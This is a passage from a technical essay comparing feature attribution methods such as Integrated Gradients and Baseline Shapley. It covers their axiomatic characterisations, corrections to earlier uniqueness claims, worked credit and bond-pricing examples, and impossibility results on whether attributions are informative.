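| Baseline Shapley | 29, 8 | 24, 12 | 5, −4 |

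The same construction works for any model whose slopes are bounded. If the output at the baseline isn't zero, we subtract it first. This doesn't change any attribution, because every feature is a dummy in a constant function.

### Two uniqueness results

If cost-sharing axioms allow only one way to divide $g$ and $h$, they allow only one attribution for $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi combine this with two of Friedman and Moulin's theorems to get two uniqueness results. Both assume linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi treat as part of what attribution means. Apart from minor technical conditions, adding demand monotonicity leaves Baseline Shapley as the only method, while adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients.

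Proportionality is the average-cost property, applied when the baseline is zero. Raising a feature can lower a model's output, so demand monotonicity applies only to features whose increase never lowers it.

The serial rule drops out because it isn't scale invariant, and features such as age and blood pressure have no common unit.

No attribution method that satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy can always satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality. The cost-sharing proof shows this even without the reduction, because it used only budget balance (the counterpart of completeness), additivity and dummy. A small neural network can compute the proof's two cost functions exactly using ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

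### Where the transfer went wrong

The uniqueness results are less secure than this impossibility because they rely on assumptions about cost functions that don't hold for models. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan wrote only that they suspected Friedman's theorem on path rules had an analogue for attribution. In 2017, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" stated as fact that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It cited Friedman's 2004 article, on the grounds that cost sharing is attribution with the baseline at zero. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the uniqueness claim is false.

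The term "path method" is part of the trouble, because the 2017 definition uses a single path, while Friedman's theorem also allows averages over many paths. Baseline Shapley is such an average and satisfies all four axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in a remark. The claim can therefore be true only if path methods include averages.

The definition also doesn't forbid paths that turn back, although the accompanying discussion and Friedman's theorem both assume that paths never do. Cost sharing excludes paths that turn back by banning negative shares, but attribution has to allow negative values.

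Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample. Let the model be $z_1z_2$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$. A method could raise feature 2 to 1, then raise feature 1 to 1, and then lower feature 2 back to 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 when feature 1 rises and returns to 0 when feature 2 falls, so the attributions are 1 for feature 1 and $-1$ for feature 2. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of paths that never turn back can produce these attributions, because feature 2 stays at 0 on such paths and so does the output.

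If the model is $z_1(1-z_2)$ instead, the same path gives feature 2 all the credit, even though only feature 1 differs between the baseline and the input. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, but along this path it rises only when feature 2 returns to 0. The 2017 paper said that completeness guarantees some credit to a feature if it is the only one that differs and the output changes. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this holds for paths that never turn back, but not for attribution methods in general.

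Affine scale invariance doesn't exclude paths that turn back either, since one can stretch such a path to fit any baseline and input. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method satisfying the four axioms is an average of paths when these are allowed. The paths would still need a limit on their length. For the model $z_1z_2$, each trip around the edge of the unit square can add 1 to one feature's attribution and subtract 1 from the other's, so an average over paths with more and more trips may not converge.

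The 2020 reduction has a related gap. Friedman and Moulin's theorems cover only rules that give non-negative shares, but linearity and affine scale invariance don't ensure that a method's shares of $g$ and $h$ are non-negative. Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample is a model with one feature and a method that assigns it $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. This method satisfies both axioms but gives a negative share of every rising cost. The counterexample refutes the reduction as Sundararajan and Najmi stated it, but it doesn't directly refute the two uniqueness results, because the method violates completeness.

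### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Methods can still give negative attributions for other models. In the first counterexample, $z_1z_2$ never falls on the way from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, so the axiom rules out the attribution of $-1$.

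With this addition, Friedman's theorem carries over. For models with continuous slopes, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of paths that never turn back. The proof resembles the 2020 reduction. It first shows that the model's behaviour outside the box between the baseline and the input is irrelevant. It then moves the baseline to zero and adds a linear function so that the output never falls. The new axiom ensures that the resulting cost function has non-negative shares, so Friedman's theorem applies. Since the axioms determine how to divide the linear function, one can subtract it at the end.

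The theorem also holds for networks with ReLU units, provided that almost none of the paths run along a kink for any stretch. The same axiom fixes the reduction and the uniqueness results of 2020.

Sun and Sundararajan already had a slightly stronger axiom in 2011. Under it, if the output never falls as a feature rises, whatever the values of the other features, then a rise in that feature can't receive a negative attribution. The 2017 list included no such axiom.

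For Integrated Gradients, the gap is smaller than it looks. The derivation of the Aumann-Shapley shares of the cube from proportional shares and scale invariance doesn't depend on the signs of the shares, and the same is true for other polynomials. Non-negativity matters when extending the result from polynomials to other functions. If a polynomial has nearly the same slopes as the model, adding a small linear function gives a polynomial that rises at least as fast as the model, and subtracting it gives one that rises no faster. Non-decreasing positivity then implies that the model's attributions lie between those of the two polynomials.

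For Baseline Shapley, demand monotonicity has much the same effect. Suppose a feature gets zero attribution when it equals its baseline value. If the output never falls as the feature rises, demand monotonicity then keeps the attribution from becoming negative as the feature rises above its baseline. In the counterexample with attributions of 1 and $-1$, feature 2 receives a negative attribution although it hasn't changed, so the method violates the condition that an unchanged feature gets zero.

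Non-decreasing positivity is harder to require inside a network. Researchers also divide a model's output among its hidden neurons, using a measure called conductance. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the neurons' values trace a path, and conductance uses that path to assign each neuron its share. A neuron's value can rise and then fall along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that paths that reverse direction can be useful.

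### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. The symmetry condition here applies only to interchangeable features with the same input value and the same baseline value. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that other paths also satisfy this condition.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example in which feature $i$ follows

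$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

If two features change by the same amount, they move together, as on the straight line. Otherwise the path bends. In the running example, the path is $(2t^4, t)$, and the attributions are about 22.67 and 4.33 instead of the straight line's 18 and 9. Symmetry does not apply here because the two features have different values.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove four characterisations that avoid these problems.

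| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never turn back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity |

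In the first row, affine scale invariance forces the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input. For example, a change of units can turn changes of 2 and 1 into changes of 1 and 1. Symmetry requires a straight path for changes of 1 and 1, so the path for changes of 2 and 1 must also be straight.

The second row gives the corrected version of the 2020 result. Dummy and symmetry aren't on the list because they follow from the other axioms.

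The third row builds on Young's 1985 theorem about product managers. Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in different models. If the first feature's marginal effect is never larger than the second's between the baseline and the input, its attribution per unit of change can't be larger either. In addition, a feature that hasn't changed gets nothing. In the running example, the two features have the same marginal effect everywhere, so their attributions per unit must be equal. The features change by 3 units in total and the output changes by 27, which gives 9 per unit and attributions of 18 and 9.

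The axiom in the fourth row applies to models that are products of powers of the features' changes, and requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its exponent. If the model is $z_1^{100}z_2$ and both features rise from 0 to 2, feature 1 gets 100/101 of the output. The continuity axiom applies to models that have a Taylor series, which approximates a function by polynomials of increasing degree. It requires the attributions for those polynomials to approach the attributions for the model.

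The first three results also cover networks with ReLU units wherever Integrated Gradients is defined, although the third requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks. For the fourth, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU unit with a smooth curve. As the curves approach the original units, the attributions approach those of the original network, provided that no stretch of the straight line lies on a kink.

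These results don't support the method equally. The first considers only single-path methods, which excludes Baseline Shapley. The fourth assumes how every product of powers is divided, which is most of what a theorem should derive. The second and third start from broader classes of methods and derive the straight line from general axioms, so anyone who rejects Integrated Gradients has to reject at least one of those axioms.

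*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, objects that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection is too strong, because the second and third results fix only the class. The taxonomy also still lists symmetry as the axiom that completes the original 2017 characterisation, even though the bent path satisfies every axiom on that list.

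A similar mistake occurred with SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and justified with another of Young's theorems from game theory. They claimed that their consistency axiom made symmetry redundant. Consistency means that a feature's attribution can't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) shows that symmetry is necessary and proves the corrected theorem in full. Sundararajan and Najmi had already given a counterexample in 2020. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and a method always switches them from 0 to 1 in the same order, crediting each with the change in output. The third feature gets all the credit because the output stays at 0 until that feature is switched on. This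 method satisfies consistency and the other two axioms that Lundberg and Lee kept, but the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

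## How should one choose between attribution methods?

Serial attribution methods are seldom an option because most models mix features that have no common unit. Pixels are an exception, since they all measure brightness on one scale. But the serial rule's main attraction is its upper bound, which protects small users from the costs of large ones, and features have no interests to protect. For most models, that leaves a choice between Baseline Shapley, which satisfies demand monotonicity, and Integrated Gradients, which satisfies proportionality.

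### Models on which the methods agree

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions when the model is the sum of a multilinear part and a separable part, so the choice between them doesn't matter. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that many common statistical models have this form. They include linear regression, with or without products of different features, and additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add the results.

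Integrated Gradients and one version of SHAP must give identical results on a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this agreement to check its code, since a mismatch would reveal a programming error. The two methods can differ on a network with ReLU units.

A neural network fitted to additive data is not exactly additive, so the methods can disagree about the network even where they would agree about the function that generated the data. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations from an additive function of five features, fitted a ReLU network, and found only small differences between the methods at 100 points. They then used a function of eight features on which the methods disagree, and fitting a network did not widen the gap by much.

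They conclude that the choice can be based on convenience, and recommend Baseline Shapley as more widely applicable because it also works for decision trees. However, their simulations drew the features independently, and the methods can differ a great deal when features are correlated or when a feature's effect shrinks as its value increases.

### One loan, two explanations

Suppose a lender will lend up to the smaller of two amounts, one supported by the applicant's income and the other by her collateral. Her income supports 5 and her collateral supports 1, so her limit is 1. The model is $\min(z_1, z_2)$, the function that gave the price of the dance class, and the baseline is zero for both features.

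Integrated Gradients raises the features along the line $(5t, t)$. Collateral is the smaller amount along the whole line, so only its increase raises the limit, and the attributions are 0 for income and 1 for collateral. Baseline Shapley uses only the corners, where each feature is either at zero or at its full value. The limit is zero when either feature is zero, so whichever feature is added last contributes the whole 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

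Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and input, but their February 2020 preprint gives the Baseline Shapley attributions as 2.5 and −1.5. Those numbers don't follow from their definition. The minimum never falls as a feature rises, so no feature can get a negative attribution.

Leaving a missing feature out of the minimum, instead of setting it to zero, reproduces the printed numbers. Income alone then allows a loan of 5, and collateral alone a loan of 1. If income is added first, it contributes 5 and collateral contributes −4. If collateral is added first, it contributes 1 and income contributes 0. The averages are 2.5 for income and −1.5 for collateral. Sundararajan and Najmi interpret them as income pushing the limit up and collateral pulling it down, which is a sensible reading of this calculation but not of Baseline Shapley.

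With the correct numbers, the applicant learns something different from each method. Integrated Gradients identifies collateral as the bottleneck, since more collateral would raise her limit and more income would not. But she could easily take the 0 for income to mean that her income was irrelevant, when without it she would get no loan. Baseline Shapley reflects that both were necessary, but doesn't show which one to improve.

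Now suppose she pledges enough collateral to support 10, which raises her limit to 5. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 2.5, while Integrated Gradients gives income all 5. Under Integrated Gradients, collateral's attribution has fallen from 1 to 0, even though the extra collateral raised her limit. A club's share also fell in the dance class when it sent more people.

The baseline matters here as well. An applicant with a limit of 1 probably wants to know why it is so low, not why it is above zero. If we compare her with someone whose income and collateral both support 5, only the collateral differs, and both methods attribute the entire difference of −4 to it. For rejected applicants, Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get zero, and the explanation covers only what she can change.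 The drawback is that she has to keep the comparison in mind when she reads the numbers.

Proportionality is one reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. Suppose a score is the cube of an applicant's total income, and she earns 5 from one job and 1 from another, for a score of 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 points to the first job and 36 to the second, which is 36 points per unit of income from either job. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46, so a unit of income from the first job gets 34 points and a unit from the second gets 46, even though the score depends only on total income.

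Baseline Shapley also depends on how the data are laid out. If the lender lists the first job's income in five columns of 1 each, the six features are interchangeable and get 36 points each, so the first job's total rises from 170 to 180. Integrated Gradients gives it 180 either way. This is the problem of splitting demands again, but here the person preparing the data does the splitting, possibly by accident.

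### Models that have to be monotone

In finance, people often know the direction of an effect before they fit a model. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) gives the example of credit scoring, where the probability of default should rise with the number of missed payments. A lender may require its model to follow this pattern. If the attribution to missed payments then falls as their number rises, a reader will wrongly suspect a fault in the model.

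Chen and Gao (2024) test both methods against a list of such requirements in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*. The table gives their results and the per-unit comparison that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call symmetric monotonicity.

| Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that can only raise the output, and is above its baseline value, never gets a negative attribution | yes | yes |
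| Its attribution never falls as the feature rises (demand monotonicity) | yes | no |
| If each further unit matters less, attribution per unit falls; if each matters more, it rises | yes | yes |
| If one model is always more sensitive to a feature than another model, the feature gets at least as much in the first | yes | yes |
| If one feature always matters more per unit than another, it gets at least as much per unit | no | yes |
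| If the training data fill a convex region, the method uses only inputs from that region | no | yes |

**A bond.** Chen and Gao's main example of the failure in the second row is a bond that pays a principal $c$ after $T$ years and nothing before then. At an interest rate $r$ it is worth $ce^{-rT}$ today. With the baseline at zero for both the rate and the principal, Integrated Gradients gives the rate

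$$-c\,\frac{1 - (1 + rT)e^{-rT}}{rT},$$

while Baseline Shapley gives it $-\tfrac12 c\,(1 - e^{-rT})$. For a principal of 100 and a maturity of 30 years, the results are as follows.

| Interest rate | Price of the bond | Rate's attribution, Integrated Gradients | Rate's attribution, Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16.53 | −29.84 | −41.74 |
| 10% | 4.98 | −26.70 | −47.51 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −16.38 | −49.88 |

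As the rate rises from 6% to 20%, the bond loses nearly all its remaining value, but Integrated Gradients attributes a smaller and smaller loss to the rate. This happens because the principal grows from zero along the same line. At a high rate, most of the discounting happens early on the line, when there is little principal to discount. For a 30-year bond the problem begins at about 6%, though Chen and Gao associate it with very high interest rates, such as those of the 1980s.

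The two methods agree if the baseline principal is also 100, because then only the rate differs. Both attribute the whole fall in price to the rate. That fall is 83.47 at 6% and 99.75 at 20%.

Chen and Gao also trained neural networks on about 124,000 records of option prices from 2008. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it loses value as the market rises. When they varied the stock index between 1220 and 1320, the index's attribution under Integrated Gradients did not always fall as the index rose. This happened near the option's fixed price, where its value curves most sharply. Under Baseline Shapley, the attribution fell as the index rose, as it should.

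Integrated Gradients is provably demand monotone when a feature's effect never weakens as the feature rises, as the Aumann-Shapley rule is under the same condition. The value of a call option, which is the right to buy a stock at a fixed price, meets this condition with respect to the stock price. But the theorem covers only inputs above the baseline. It no longer applies when a crash pushes the stock price below the baseline, where the option's value responds less and less to further falls.

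*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) finds that Baseline Shapley explains a model well when the only requirement is that single features push in a known direction. When one feature must always matter more than another, Integrated Gradients gives reasonable explanations on average. The paper gives the example of late payments, where a payment more than three months late should count for more than one that is less late.

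Suppose a model scores risk as the cube of a weighted count of late payments, in which a long delay counts 1.1 and a short one counts 1. An applicant has one short delay and two long ones, so the score is $3.2^3$, or about 32.77. Baseline Shapley gives 11.56 to the short delay and 21.21 to the two long ones, or 10.60 each. The long delays get more in total, but each gets less than the short delay, which makes the short delay look worse. Integrated Gradients gives 10.24 to the short delay and 11.26 to each long one.

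*Shapley in Context* (2026) proves that Baseline Shapley satisfies the first two requirements in the table and applies those requirements to sentences about companies. When the baseline is a neutral sentence, "stable" should get a positive attribution, and "strong" a larger one.

Baseline Shapley can require a model's output for combinations of feature values that never occur. On 1 August 2008 the S&P 500 stood at about 1270, and the market's expected volatility was about 0.23. By 21 November the index had fallen to 756 and volatility had reached 0.81. To divide the change in an option's price between these two features, Baseline Shapley needs the model's output at an index of 1270 with a volatility of 0.81, and at 756 with 0.23. Volatility tends to rise when prices fall, so the training data contain no days like these, and the network has to extrapolate. The straight line between the two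 dates' values passes close to days that did occur.

Chen and Gao prefer Baseline Shapley when demand monotonicity is crucial, but advise against it when it would need inputs outside the training data, as in a financial crisis. A bank that holds put options during a crisis would want both to preserve demand monotonicity and to avoid such inputs. Together with some technical conditions, additivity, dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave only random-order methods, all of which evaluate the model on such inputs, mixing baseline and actual values. The bank can therefore have both properties only by giving up additivity, dummy or scale invariance.

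The advantage of the straight line also depends on the shape of the data. If the observed days lie along a curve, points on the straight line between two of them may be just as unfamiliar to the model. In image recognition, the line from a black image to a picture passes through dimmed copies of the picture, which the model may rarely have seen. Sundararajan and Najmi still consider these dimmed copies more realistic than the inputs Baseline Shapley constructs, in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged.

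### Attributing risk

Banks care about risk as well as predicted values, and Chen extends Baseline Shapley to divide risk. Suppose a portfolio holds two uncorrelated assets whose returns have standard deviations of 3 and 4. The standard deviation of the portfolio's return is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

Linearity has to be dropped in this setting because the portfolio's risk is not the sum of its assets' separate risks. If the portfolio held only the first asset, completeness and dummy would assign that asset a risk of 3 and the second asset none. If it held only the second, they would assign the second a risk of 4 and the first none. Linearity would then make the attributions for the combined portfolio add up to 7, but completeness requires them to add up to 5.

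One can still apply Shapley's formula to the risk of each group of assets. Suppose two assets have risks of 3 and 4 when held alone and 5 when held together. The first adds 3 if it comes first and $5 - 4 = 1$ if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2, and the other's is 3. Neither share exceeds the asset's risk when held alone, and Chen proves that this always holds for a sum of assets if the risk of combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The main rival is Euler's decomposition, which multiplies each holding by its marginal effect on the risk and gives shares of 1.80 and 3.20.

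These are the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley shares of the same cost function, with the two holdings as the demands. Chen objects that Euler's decomposition works only when doubling every holding doubles the risk. The Aumann-Shapley integral doesn't require this condition, so the objection applies to Euler's formula but not to the approach behind it.

### What should replace a missing feature?

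Shapley's theorem starts from a number $v(S)$ for every group $S$ and shows how to divide $v(N)$. It does not say where those numbers come from. Baseline Shapley calculates $v(S)$ by setting the features outside $S$ to their baseline values. Another way is to average the model's output over all the training examples that match the input on the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

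Shapley's formula and the uniqueness theorem are the same in both cases, but the attributions can be very different. Sundararajan and Najmi call the second method conditional-expectation Shapley and report that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way.

In one of their examples, the model has two features and outputs $z_2^2$, so it ignores feature 1. Almost all the training examples are $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, and a very few are $(5,5)$. The average output is close to 2.5. For the input $(5,5)$ the output is 25, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the features. In this data, if either feature is 5, the other is too, and the output is 25. Whichever feature is considered first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each about 11.25. Feature 1 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, whereas Baseline Shapley gives it none.

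The dummy axiom still holds for $v$. Feature 1 is a dummy in the model $f$ but not in $v$, because learning its value changes the expected output. Shapley's axioms apply to $v$, but people who read an explanation care about $f$.

The effect appears with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood test. Conditional-expectation Shapley still gave weight to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

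The conditional method is also fragile. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, any single feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and all ten features get equal attributions regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of random noise is enough to cause this. One can average over similar patients instead of exact matches, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

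The conditional method can also violate demand monotonicity. Suppose the model is $100z_1 + z_2$ and the data consist of $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers. The method gives feature 2 an attribution of about 16.08 for the input $(1,0)$ but about −7.92 for $(1,1)$, although the higher value of feature 2 adds 1 to the output. This happens because $z_2 = 0$ occurs in these data only when $z_1 = 1$, so a low value of feature 2 implies a high value of feature 1. A lender that chose a Shapley method for its monotonicity would lose that property by removing features in this way.

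One argument for conditional values is that they describe the data as well as the model, which may be what the reader wants. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, cites a 2020 paper by Lundberg, Lee and two co-authors which proposes that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone explaining the model should be "true to the model", and someone exploring relationships in the data should be "true to the data".

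Suppose a lender's model doesn't use an applicant's sex but relies on a feature closely correlated with it. An auditor who asks whether the model takes sex as an input needs a method that gives unused features zero. If the auditor asks whether an applicant's sex helps to predict the model's decisions, a positive conditional value is informative, and zero would be misleading. However, the value's size is a poor measure of how much sex helps. In the example with 22.5 to divide, feature 1 alone would have predicted the whole difference, but it got only half.

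Rozenfeld rejects conditional values for causal reasons. With two features, the conditional Shapley value averages the attributions from two possible causal directions. If feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 1 should get the entire 22.5, because changing it would change feature 2. If feature 2 causes feature 1, feature 1 should get nothing. The average of 11.25 is correct in neither case, and the calculation assumes that correlated features cause each other. This is a strong argument against reading conditional values as causal effects, but a weaker one against using them only to learn what one feature reveals about the predictions.

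Rozenfeld prefers the marginal method, which replaces missing features with values from randomly chosen training examples, whether or not those examples match the input on the remaining features. This is Baseline Shapley averaged over many baselines, so it still satisfies dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity. It is useful when there is no obvious single baseline.

It may also evaluate the model on impossible inputs, such as a ten-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld considers this a practical difficulty that better data or models can reduce, but considers the flaw in the conditional method fundamental. The two methods are certain to agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in a loan application.

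The table sets out the choice by use.

| Use | Axiom or property that matters | Method | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, possibly with products of different features | None separates the methods | Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients | None from this choice; the baseline still matters |
| Score that must rise with a feature, as in credit | Demand monotonicity | Baseline Shapley | Mixed inputs that may never occur; results depend on how the data are split into columns |
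| Comparing features unit for unit, such as short and long payment delays | Proportionality, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated Gradients | A favourable feature's attribution can fall as the feature rises |
| Features that move together, as in a market crash | Using only inputs between the baseline and the case at hand | Integrated Gradients | No demand monotonicity; less help if the data follow a curve |
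| Model built from decision trees | No need for gradients | Baseline Shapley | Exact calculation doubles with each extra feature |
| Checking whether a model uses a given feature | Dummy, applied to the model | Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients | Misses correlated stand-ins; a zero doesn't prove that the feature is unused |
| Finding out what a feature reveals about the predictions | Dummy, applied to $v$ only | Conditional-expectation Shapley | Credits unused features; sensitive to sparse data; no demand monotonicity |

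## Does satisfying the axioms make an attribution informative?

An attribution method can satisfy every axiom asked of it and still not tell users what they want to know. Take a model with one feature $t$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare

$$f(t) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2.$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in each. But if the feature rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88. A loan applicant who asks whether to raise this feature gets the same attribution from both models, even though the right answers are opposite.

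*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a general version of this example. Unlike the axioms in Friedman and Moulin's theorem, the axioms here can hold together, but satisfying them doesn't answer the user's question. Another difficulty is that when many models fit the same data equally well, an attribution can be correct for each model and still change whenever the developer retrains.

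Papers often confuse these results. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what users can learn from attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly describes the theorem as a clash between reasonable requirements.

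### Any attribution fits any behaviour near the input

To see how little the attribution restricts the model, pick any number $a$ and let

$$h_a(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - a + (2a-1)\,t & \text{if } t \le \tfrac12, \\ t & \text{if } t \ge \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at $t = \tfrac12$. The output is $1-a$ at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the attribution is $a$. Near the input, all these models are identical, and raising the feature raises the output. The attribution can still be 1, 0 or −100, depending on how the model behaves far from the input. If the right piece is replaced with a falling one, such as $2 - t$, adjusting the line on the left can again give any attribution.

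The construction extends to models with many features by using a model that depends on only one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. By Sun and Sundararajan's lemma on separable costs, any method that satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy is linear. The theorem therefore applies to Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and every other average of paths.

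The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the model behaves near the input either like a function $g_0$ or like a different function $g_1$. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide between the two, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that behave like $g_0$ there, and sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. For any complete and linear method,

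$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof builds one model that behaves like $g_0$ near the input and another that behaves like $g_1$ there. Every attribution is zero in both models. Let $p$ be the probability that the user chooses $g_1$ when all attributions are zero. The user is right about the first model with probability $1-p$ and about the second with probability $p$, so specificity is at most $1-p$ and sensitivity is at most $p$.

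The construction works under two conditions. The baseline, or at least some of the baselines if the method averages over several, must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include functions that follow a given curve near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and dividing a feature's attribution by its change from the baseline gives their exact slope. Requiring the model to rise with a feature also restricts the construction, because it excludes models like $g$, but the user then knows the direction of the feature's effect without an attribution.

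Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome measure. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that features vary continuously, while a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference can still fail for on/off features. Suppose the model is $z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$, both features are on, and the baseline has both off. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give both features zero, although switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

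### How often does this happen in practice?

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions may be more informative for a trained network than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider random models of the form $ax^n - x$ with the input at 1, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models whenever the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof also assumes that the baselines average zero, a condition they leave out of the statement.

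The omission matters because the attribution is a much better guide to the slope when the baseline is close to the input. If $n = 2$ and the baseline is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in 31% of models. If the baseline is always 0.8, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$, and the signs differ in only about 2% of models.

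The experiments use five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks and picked 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded the model's actual outputs, and asked two questions:

- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
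- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable changes?

They answered the first question using the attribution's value and the second using its size, with 40 different cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

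This is good evidence against reading the sign of an attribution as advice, but weaker evidence that attributions contain no useful information. Suppose a score equals income, the baseline is the average income of 5, and the applicant earns 3. Her income gets an attribution of −2, which under the test's interpretation means that earning more would lower her score. Dividing the attribution by her income minus the baseline, also −2, gives the correct slope of 1. The experiments didn't include this correction. Its absence may partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with the average, since no input lies below the minimum.

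### Defining the task first

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state precisely what they want to know and then look for a way to find it out. Often the simplest way is to query the model. Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and that the output can't change faster than the feature does. If the output changes by 0.01 at some point, it must still differ from its original value at every point less than 0.01 away, so five queries spaced 0.01 apart will detect the change.

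The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They note that limiting how fast the output can change doesn't make the attributions informative, because the models in the proof can also satisfy such a limit.

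They also recommend the gradient for sufficiently small changes, but they overstate their formal result by claiming that one radius works for all differentiable models. For any radius $r$, the model $z^2/r$ has a slope of zero at $z = 0$, just as a constant model does, but its output changes by $r$ when $z$ rises from $0$ to $r$. To rely on the gradient, a user needs to know how quickly the slope can change.

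Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this requirement into a general theory. They start with the set of models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if the models in this set that also match the explanation form a less complex set. Complexity here means how well the models in a set can fit random noise, so an explanation that rules out some models is still uninformative if the remaining ones can fit noise just as well.

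By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those with small slopes and little curvature. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. The developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues argue that without such additional information, current explanations are unsuitable for purposes such as the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

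An explanation can fail this demanding definition and still answer a particular question. Under the dummy axiom, a non-zero attribution proves that the model uses the feature. The set of possible models remains very complex, but the attribution is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses that feature.

### When several models fit equally well

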